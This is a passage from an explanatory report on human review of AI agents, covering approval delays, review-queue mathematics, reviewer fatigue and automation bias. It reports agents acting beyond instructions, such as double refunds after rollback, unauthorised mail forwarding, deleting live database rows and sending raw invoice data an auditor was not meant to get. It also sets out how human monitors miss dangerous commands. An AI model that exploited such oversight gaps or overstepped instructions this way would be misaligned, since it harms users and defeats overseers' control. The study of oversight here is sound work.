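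Rollback can only undo changes within the system's control. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Restoring an agent can also repeat those outside effects. Suppose the shop's agent pays the £80 kettle refund, then crashes, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that demonstrated double payments of this kind, as well as unauthorised mail forwarding, in existing agent frameworks. *Always-On Agents* notes that a restored agent can also regain a permission that someone has since withdrawn. The usual remedy is to keep a separate log of outside effects that isn't rolled back, so that the software can check whether the refund has already gone out.

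### Approvals that are out of date

A delay can also turn a correct approval into a wrong one. Suppose an employee approves the kettle refund at noon, a colleague refunds the customer by phone at three, and the system pays the approved refund at six. The shop has then paid twice. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often an approved action stops being acceptable in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. They used a fixed rule to judge each proposed action, then applied the same rule to the same action eight steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals, depending on the system, were no longer valid. In a system that updates four times a second, eight steps take two seconds, and a language model might take that long to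 return its verdict.

Shraga and colleagues reduced the problem by estimating how long each approval would stay valid. Their method divides the distance to the safety limit by the recent rate of change. For example, if a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 7%, and has been changing by half a percentage point per step, the approval stays valid for about six steps. After that, the system uses a safe fallback. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more actions, including good ones. In one test on the sensor network, however, the method eliminated expired approvals without lowering average performance. The estimate can still be wrong if conditions change suddenly.

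A quicker reviewer would help in the marketplace, where the share of verdicts that changed in either direction rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. It would do little in two of the other systems, where nearly half of the verdicts had already changed after one step and waiting longer made little difference.

The alternative is to check again when the action runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies what that second check should test. In its example, an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed validation. If someone adds an audit note before the release, the record changes but the release is still safe, whereas if the data fails a new validation, the record changes and the release becomes unsafe. A check for any change to the record would block the release in both cases, while a check of the actual safety conditions would block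 it only in the second.

They tested 16 kinds of operation on a real database, with changes timed to arrive just before the agent's action took effect.

| Check when the action runs | Harmless changes that block the action | Unsafe actions, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Not applicable | 45.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0% |
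| Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions and then acting in a separate step was no better than not checking at all, because the conditions could change between the two. The check and the action have to happen as a single operation. This added almost no delay, as the safety-condition check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

The zeros in the last row hold only for hazards that the stated conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards outside those conditions, and all five got through. The finding is still useful for human review, because a reviewer can attach conditions to an approval. The shop's employee could approve the refund "if nobody has refunded this order", and the payment system could check that condition at six o'clock. The approval could then wait for hours without risking a double refund.

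### When the reviewer never answers

If the reviewer never responds, an approval gate stalls the agent, while a veto window lets the action through. For approval gates, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer. If nobody responds, the system should fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

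Blocking is the better default if the expected harm of going ahead exceeds the value of acting now. In the earlier example, the expected harm was $50 per action, so if none of the loss is recoverable, the agent should go ahead without an answer only when acting now is worth more than about $50. If someone would notice the mistake and recover 90% of the loss, the threshold falls to about $5. Doing a routine database deletion immediately is rarely worth that much.

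Railway gives customers 48 hours to veto a deletion, using a restoration link it sends them by email. This works well for a live database, because people complain within minutes when it goes missing. It protects an archive that nobody opens for months less well. If an agent deleted one at six on a Friday evening, it would be permanently gone by six on Sunday, possibly before anyone had read the email.

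The window causes problems for people who did mean to delete something. One customer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards their storage limit, and Railway gave them no way to speed up the deletion. Another user, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw a volume still listed after deleting it, concluded that the command had failed and kept rerunning it. An agent could easily make the same mistake unless the system clearly reports that the deletion is pending.

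A time limit on the request doesn't limit how long the approval lasts. If a reviewer approves an action within ten minutes but the agent runs it the next morning, the approval may be out of date. Standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action without asking again, carry the same risk for longer. AWS recommends tying each one to a specific command or resource and making it revocable. For riskier actions, it recommends either ruling out standing approvals or asking the reviewer to reconfirm them at set intervals.

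## How much a review queue can handle

An approval that comes too late may be useless, and the delay depends largely on how many other items are in the queue. Waits can become very long even when reviewers have enough time, on average, to review every item.

### Why waits grow before reviewers are fully busy

Suppose the shop's reviewer needs six minutes per reply on average, and so can handle ten an hour. If replies arrived exactly six minutes apart and each took exactly six minutes, none would wait. In practice, three sometimes arrive together, or one takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer falls behind. The reviewer can catch up only in spare time, and spare time that comes while the queue is empty can't be saved for later. The less spare time there is, the longer each backlog lasts, and the more likely another rush is to begin before the reviewer has cleared the last one.

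**Utilisation**, written ρ (rho), is the share of the reviewer's available time that arriving work takes up. Eight six-minute replies an hour take 48 minutes, so utilisation is 80%. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average time an item waits before a single reviewer starts on it:

mean wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + *c*²) / 2] × mean review time

Here *c*² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, so it equals 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean. With *c*² = 1, the shop's reviewer would produce these waits:

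| Replies arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 8 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 18 |

From the first row to the last, the workload grows by 19% and the wait becomes almost five times as long. If ten or more replies arrive per hour, the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate continues.

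Variable review times make this worse, because one long review holds up everything behind it. If nine replies in ten took two minutes to review and the tenth took 42, the mean would still be six minutes, but *c*² would be 4. At eight arrivals an hour, the average wait would be 60 minutes instead of 24.

The formula is exact if items arrive independently at random and the reviewer takes them in order. AI agents may instead submit work in bursts, for example when an overnight batch finishes. A standard approximation for this case replaces the 1 in the formula with the same measure of variability, calculated for the gaps between arrivals. If that measure were 4, the 24-minute wait would again become 60 minutes. The averages are for a queue that has been running for a long time, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits at 95% utilisation.

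False alarms can quickly use up a reviewer's spare capacity. The shop's automatic check escalated 64 replies over an eight-hour day, or eight an hour, and 49 of the 64 were false alarms. If its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, it would escalate ten more replies a day, and the average wait would triple to more than 70 minutes. At 7%, it would escalate about 84 replies a day to a reviewer who can handle 80. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that when most of an AI agent's actions are harmless, even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm the reviewers.

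### When faster drafts make a longer queue

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the waiting-time formula to teams that review AI drafts, using a mathematical model with illustrative numbers rather than data from real teams. In the model, people either do a task by hand or review an AI's draft of it. If the reviewer misses an error, the task comes back to the same team as rework.

The chance that a task comes back depends on the review time *r*:

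*p*(*r*) = *m* + (*w* − *m*) × e^(−κ*r*)

Let *p*(*r*) be the chance that a task still has an undetected error after *r* minutes of review. Without review, this chance is *w*. Review lowers it towards *m*, the share of tasks with errors that no amount of review would find. The reviewer's skill, κ (kappa), determines how fast it falls, and each extra minute helps less than the one before. The average human time per task is *r* plus *p*(*r*) times the average rework time.

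Suppose that five tasks arrive each hour. By hand, each takes ten minutes on average, with *c*² = 0.5. With AI, a person reviews each draft for four minutes, but 5% of tasks come back and need another 80 minutes. That averages eight minutes per task, a saving of a fifth. The waits are:

- **By hand:** utilisation is 83%, so the average wait is 5 × 0.75 × 10 = 37.5 minutes.
- **With AI:** utilisation is only 67%, but a mixture of 4-minute and 84-minute tasks has a *c*² of 4.75. The average wait is 2 × 2.875 × 8 = 46 minutes.

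Tasks can wait longer even though the team does less work, because the occasional 84-minute job blocks the queue. Whether this happens depends on how busy the team is.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 37.5 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 5.5 | 82.5 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 6 | Grows without limit | 92 minutes |

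AI lengthens the wait below about 5.3 tasks an hour and shortens it above that. A lightly loaded team gains little from the time saved and still suffers from the long jobs, while for a team near its limit the time saved matters more. In general, if *T* is the mean time per task with AI and *T*₀ the mean time by hand, with the other symbols marked the same way, AI shortens the wait only when

(1 + *c*²) / (1 + *c*₀²) < (*T*₀ / *T*)² × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ₀)

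At five tasks an hour, the left side is 3.83 and the right side is 3.13, so the condition fails. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that if all tasks are alike and both methods can keep up, using AI for all the tasks or none of them gives the shortest wait.

The calculation treats a review and its rework as one block of time, although rework usually arrives later. If rework arrived at random times as separate jobs, the same formula would give a wait of 42 minutes, which is shorter than the first estimate but still longer than the wait for work done by hand.

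More careful review can shorten the queue. Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong and that every two minutes of review halves the chance of missing the error. Four minutes of review would then leave errors in 5% of drafts, as in the example, and six minutes would leave them in 2.5%. The average time per task would still be eight minutes, but the wait would fall from 46 minutes to 27.5 because there would be half as many long jobs. Too much review would lengthen the wait again, to 50 minutes if each draft got ten minutes of review.

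### Why a busy reviewer might check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how long a rational reviewer should spend on each draft. After a glance, the reviewer estimates the chance of an error as π. Reviewing for *r* minutes lowers the risk to π × e^(−κ*r*). Each minute has a cost, θ (theta), because everything else in the queue waits longer, and a missed error costs *K*. The reviewer therefore minimises

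θ*r* + *K*π × e^(−κ*r*)

Another minute is worthwhile as long as the loss it prevents, κ*K*π × e^(−κ*r*), is greater than θ. For a low-risk draft, even the start of a review fails this test. The reviewer should skip any draft whose risk is below

π* = θ / (κ*K*)

and review a riskier one until its remaining risk has fallen to π*.

Suppose that a missed error costs the shop £80 and that every two minutes of review still halves the remaining risk. On a quiet day, when a minute of the reviewer's time costs 50p, they should skip drafts with less than a 1.8% chance of error and spend about seven minutes on a draft with a 20% chance. On a busy day, when a minute costs £2, they should skip drafts with less than a 7.2% chance and spend about three minutes on the draft with a 20% chance.

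The penalty for each minute of review, θ, depends on how congested the queue is. Near full utilisation, slightly longer reviews add a lot of waiting, so θ rises steeply. But θ also determines how long reviews take, so the two have to be solved together. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, the queue becomes more congested as risky drafts become more common. The threshold for review then rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers skip more drafts even though more of them are risky.

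This would happen even with alert, conscientious reviewers. Tiredness is a separate problem, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewer fatigue can make escalating everything less safe than escalating less.

The derivation treats the cost of a missed error, *K*, as fixed, which is doubtful when the same team has to fix the error. On a busy day, 80 minutes of rework also delays everyone else, so *K* rises along with θ. If the shop counted those 80 minutes at the same cost per minute, the threshold in the example could never exceed 3.6%, however long the queue. The argument for checking less is therefore strongest when someone outside the team, such as a customer, bears the cost of missed errors.

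*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which several reviewers handle the items an AI system escalates. The system should escalate an item only if the expected loss from letting the AI decide exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay it causes for other items. That delay grows with the backlog, so the system should escalate fewer items when the backlog is longer.

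Wang and Rachev also consider what happens when the AI becomes less reliable. The best policy is then to escalate more, provided that the added harm outweighs the added congestion. This is compatible with Bartolucci and Vivo's example, which seems to point the other way, because the two models describe different changes. In Wang and Rachev's model, an item with a given risk score becomes more dangerous than before. In Bartolucci and Vivo's, more drafts show a given warning sign, but the sign means the same as before.

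### What people do under pressure

Patent examination provides the best evidence here that reviewers let more through when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied 1.4 million US applications. The patent office expects examiners to work faster as they are promoted, so each step up the pay scale cuts their allotted time per application by about 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

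Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through their promotions and found that they granted more patents as their time per application shrank. Halving the time raised the grant rate by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious, a judgment that takes especially long to justify. Owners generally renewed the resulting patents less often, and other patents cited them less, which suggests that many of the extra grants were mistakes.

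An examiner who gives no grounds for rejection has to grant the patent, so a shortage of time leads to approval, as it does with a veto window. Some promotions also reduce supervision of an examiner's work, which could itself affect grant rates, but others change only the time allotted. The study covers people reviewing patent applications from before AI drafting, and it measured the effect of allotted time rather than the length of a queue.

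Pressure can also make people rely more on a machine. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were more willing to take an algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster. Greater reliance didn't necessarily make their work worse, since participants with the better algorithm made better recommendations than those with none. Participants with the worse algorithm did slightly worse.

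People may also work faster when they see work piling up, but the waiting-time formula assumes that review times stay the same. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, ran online experiments in which about 600 people filled simulated grocery orders. Participants worked about 20% faster just after a new order arrived. If 9.5 replies arrived each hour, reducing the shop reviewer's average review time from six minutes to five would reduce the wait from 114 minutes to 19.

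Relying on this would be risky. Kagan found that hiding the queue made essentially no difference to speed or errors over the whole session, which suggests that people slowed down again in quiet periods. Most of the earlier studies he reviews found that people speed up when busy, but some found that they slow down again under very heavy loads. Reviewing also differs from picking groceries because the easiest way to review faster is to check less.

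The sequence of work made more difference. When Kagan required people to do the easy orders first, they made about 30% fewer errors than people who chose their own sequence or took orders as they came. Doing short jobs first also keeps the average wait down. But in a review queue, the difficult items might be the dangerous ones, and this rule would make them wait longest.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

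If a team working by hand can't keep up, AI helps only if it reduces the total human time per task. Bartolucci and Vivo state the condition as

review time + (chance of a miss × average rework) < time to do the task by hand

How fast the AI writes its draft doesn't appear in this condition at all. The team also has to use AI for enough of its tasks. If λ tasks arrive each hour and the team has *C* minutes of working time an hour, the minimum share is

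(λ*T*₀ − *C*) / [λ × (*T*₀ − *T*)]

Suppose seven of the earlier tasks arrive each hour. Doing them all by hand takes 70 minutes, which is more than one person can work in an hour, while doing them all with AI takes 56. The person can keep up by using AI for more than 71% of the tasks. At 7.5 tasks an hour, even using AI for every task would take the full 60 minutes, so the queue would still grow.

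A team can keep up with its review queue and still have long waits. With seven tasks an hour and AI drafts for all of them, the average wait would be more than five hours. The saving from using AI could also be an illusion, because the team's records will leave out any work that customers or another department do to deal with missed errors.

### Several reviewers and a deadline

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for several reviewers who share a queue:

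mean wait = *P* / (*n*μ − λ)

Each of the *n* reviewers can handle μ items an hour, and λ escalations arrive each hour. *P* is the chance that all reviewers are busy when a new escalation arrives. This chance depends on *n* and on utilisation. The formula assumes random arrivals and a *c*² of 1.

If two reviewers share a queue of 16 escalations an hour and spend six minutes on each, the probability *P* that an item has to wait is 71%, and the average wait is 10.7 minutes. A lone reviewer with eight escalations an hour would have an average wait of 24 minutes. Sharing a queue shortens the wait because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog.

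Besanson argues that the wait must be shorter than the time in which the action can still be undone. In his example, an agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more go to a manager, and the system refuses any order that gets no decision within ten minutes. With the shop's review times, the options would compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Average wait | Share waiting over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
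| Two reviewers, 16 escalations an hour | 10.7 minutes | 37% |
| Two reviewers, 14 escalations an hour | 5.8 minutes | 21% |
| Three reviewers, 16 escalations an hour | 1.2 minutes | 3% |
| Two reviewers, 8 escalations an hour | 1.1 minutes | 3% |

An organisation therefore can't sensibly decide what to escalate without also deciding how many reviewers to employ. Besanson suggests that an agent that plans with the rules in mind would attempt fewer forbidden actions, and that halving escalations this way can help an overloaded team more than hiring. In this example, halving escalations helps about as much as adding a third reviewer.

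In the second row, the average wait is well under ten minutes, yet about one order in five would time out before anyone looked at it. Comparing the deadline with the average wait is therefore too lenient. The true share might be somewhat lower because refused orders leave the queue, but the review itself also has to fit into the ten minutes. These figures are theoretical, so a real team would need to record its own waits.

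Wang and Rachev prove that if items that need human review for safety arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, then under any escalation rule the queue grows without limit or some of those items go unreviewed. The organisation then has to add reviewers or accept less work.

### When the work keeps growing

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a simpler test of whether review is possible at all. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the time a proper review takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. The **coverage ratio** is

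*C* / (*V* × *L*)

The shop's reviewer has 480 minutes a day and 64 escalations that take six minutes each, so coverage is 125%. If the number of escalations doubled, coverage would fall to 62.5%. The reviewer could leave 48 of the 128 unread, or read all of them in less than four minutes each. Waits can be long even when coverage is above 100%. Coverage is the reciprocal of utilisation, so 95% utilisation means 105% coverage, and the wait at that level in the earlier example was almost two hours.

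Naito writes mainly about institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Unlike that measured surge, Naito's forecasts are theoretical. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps far more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

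This applies less to a company that runs its own agents, because the company controls how much work they produce. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking approvals per hour and the age of the queue. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A limit on reviewers' hours would protect the time spent on each item, but as Naito shows, the backlog would keep growing unless incoming work was limited too.

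## Reviewer fatigue and approval by habit

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve an AI's output without thinking about it, because people who answer the same kind of request all day get used to saying yes.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The catch rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode come from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

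| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers did especially poorly on the 116 commands auto mode missed, stopping about 5% of them. At their overall rate, they would have stopped 16. In the earlier cost example, a person reviewing what auto mode had passed would therefore save 28 cents per action instead of 75, and 28 cents would pay for 17 seconds of their time.

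Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, stopping about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed level. The decline looks like fatigue, which would explain only a small share of the missed commands. If every tester had kept up the early rate, they would still have let 83% of the commands through, instead of 86%. Most testers were approving out of habit, or without understanding the command, almost from the start. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a 50th prompt, part of the decline reflects who was still being tested by then.

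### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Although the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, a developer can reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving, and shouldn't be read as growing trust.

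Many users avoid the prompts, which is better evidence that people dislike them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Reports like these leave out cases where someone read the prompt and prevented the damage, so they can't be used to calculate how often review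 catches harmful actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

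### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to the product. In a response a day later, the programmer Simon Willison readily believed that people asked to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He also pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The comparison of real sessions is the weaker evidence. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and some people save manual approval for their riskiest work, as the Gusto engineer did with production infrastructure. That alone could put more serious accidents in the manual group. How Anthropic selected sessions could also distort the result. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share with serious harm would look lower in auto mode even if the true risk were equal.

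In the experiment, people and auto mode at least judged the same commands. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out a week's work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The bigger limitation is that the prompts interrupted people who were trying to write code, and answering them was a way to get back to the task. The 13.6% figure is a fair reason for caution about approval gates during live work, but it is poor evidence about reviewers whose only task is to work through a queue of held actions.

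### When reviewing is the only task

Two smaller experiments tested approval outside coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval prompt displayed.

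| Experiment | What people were doing | How common bad requests were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding with an agent | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Only reviewing | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Only reviewing | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the overall consequence | Only reviewing | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

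Undivided attention may not explain the whole difference, because these reviewers also met bad requests far more often, and their sessions were short. Yan's participants spent under two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also mild, so missing them is less worrying. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed an unrequested public post about the user's travels.

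The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so even a fully alert reviewer can't tell from an ordinary approval prompt that anything is wrong.

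With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A prompt that also combined these facts into a single statement of the consequence reduced it to 24.2%, though that last improvement could be due to chance. Some approvals that look careless therefore happen because the reviewer lacks information. With the added information, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A team that adopted such a prompt would need to allow for longer reviews in its queue.

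Yan's experiment also tested whether fewer prompts make people more careful. For one group, a model let eight harmless actions through automatically, so these people saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who reviewed every action by hand. This suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself produce good decisions, but it isn't strong evidence against fatigue, because 18 prompts were probably too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse, blocking about 40%. They mostly chose rules that required the assistant to ask them first, and then approved its requests.

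Reviewers can't easily tell how well they are doing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface for checking an agent's record of its work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people checked a coding agent's work and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it.

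### Watching for a long time

Psychologists have studied tired watchers since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the laboratory work to Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their detection rate dropped after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In later studies, half of the decline typically came in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

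Researchers still disagree about why tired observers miss more signals. The observers might become worse at telling a signal from noise, want more evidence before they report one, or stop looking for stretches of time. If they want more evidence, they also raise fewer false alarms, which partly offsets the harm from missed signals.

Unlike the clock test, a review queue normally lets reviewers set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England and chose their own speed and breaks. Their cancer detection rate did not fall even when they read as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. As they read more cases, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for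 further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they recalled fewer women who didn't have cancer. To check that the early cases weren't different from the later ones, the researchers used data in which two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and they found the same pattern for both.

This is encouraging for delayed channels, because a held output also waits until the reviewer is ready for it. However, the readers were specialists, and two of them read each case. A similar study in Norway did find a small drop in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases. Still, a long session evidently doesn't have to ruin a review, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against limiting continuous reading time in breast screening.

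### Looking for something rare

People also miss things because those things rarely appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real searches can be harder still, because targets can be even rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of true targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

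This is another reason to put an automatic check in front of a human reviewer. Of the shop's 1,000 daily replies, 2% are wrong, compared with 23% of the 64 that the check escalates. An employee who reads only the escalated replies has fewer to read and might also notice a larger share of the wrong ones among them, although nobody has tested this on refund emails. The effect also casts doubt on the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues as a guide to everyday review, since a real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one.

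Making people take longer has not helped them find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was showing people bursts of images in which targets were common and telling them whether they had been right, but this also raised the number of false alarms.

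*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar benefit without noticeably more false alarms. In the study, 102 students searched for a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in 10% of the images. They got better at finding these Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra images with a known T through the task and gave feedback after each one. Later experiments suggested that the extra images worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped with targets resembling the ones they contained.

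Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners. A shop could similarly plant replies that give a wrong purchase date in its review queue. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the employee would get better at spotting wrong dates but might be no better at spotting an invented refund policy. Planted items also aren't always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested them and found that they did not improve detection over using a second reader.

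### Leaning on the machine

The third old finding concerns people who are given advice by a computer. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events on its gauges and map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments never did.

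With the aid, students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Without it, they missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted those instructions, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid stopped checking it even though they guessed it was only about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, so blind faith doesn't explain their behavior. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports similar behavior among professional pilots. In one simulator study, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

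The aid was still useful overall: students with it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for those without it. The harm was concentrated in the cases where the aid failed, which are the cases a human reviewer is there to catch. An employee who knows that an automatic check has passed a reply is in a similar position to the students whose aid stayed silent. The shop might get a more independent review by hiding the check's verdict until the employee has decided, but the employee would then lose any help the verdict gives.

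### A model in which more review is less safe

If attention runs down with use, sending a reviewer harmless items could leave less of it for the harmful ones. Emre Turan works this out in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan judged 83 of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic check scores each action and escalates those above a threshold, and the rest run without review. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

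*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity *C* of 25, the catch rate is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

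| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending one more action to an overloaded reviewer can do harm by making them less likely to catch later dangerous actions. Suppose a reviewer who is past capacity currently catches 60% of dangerous actions, and five more will arrive before the catch rate reaches its minimum. If one extra review lowers the chance of catching each of those five by two percentage points, the expected loss is 0.1 catches. The extra review is worthwhile only if it gains more than that, which requires the action to have more than a one-in-six chance of being dangerous. The chance for a routine file edit is far lower.

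Turan says that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that nobody has fitted it to real reviewers. The assumption guarantees that extra reviews eventually do harm, so the table illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. The actions were also deliberately difficult, which is partly why so much danger gets through.

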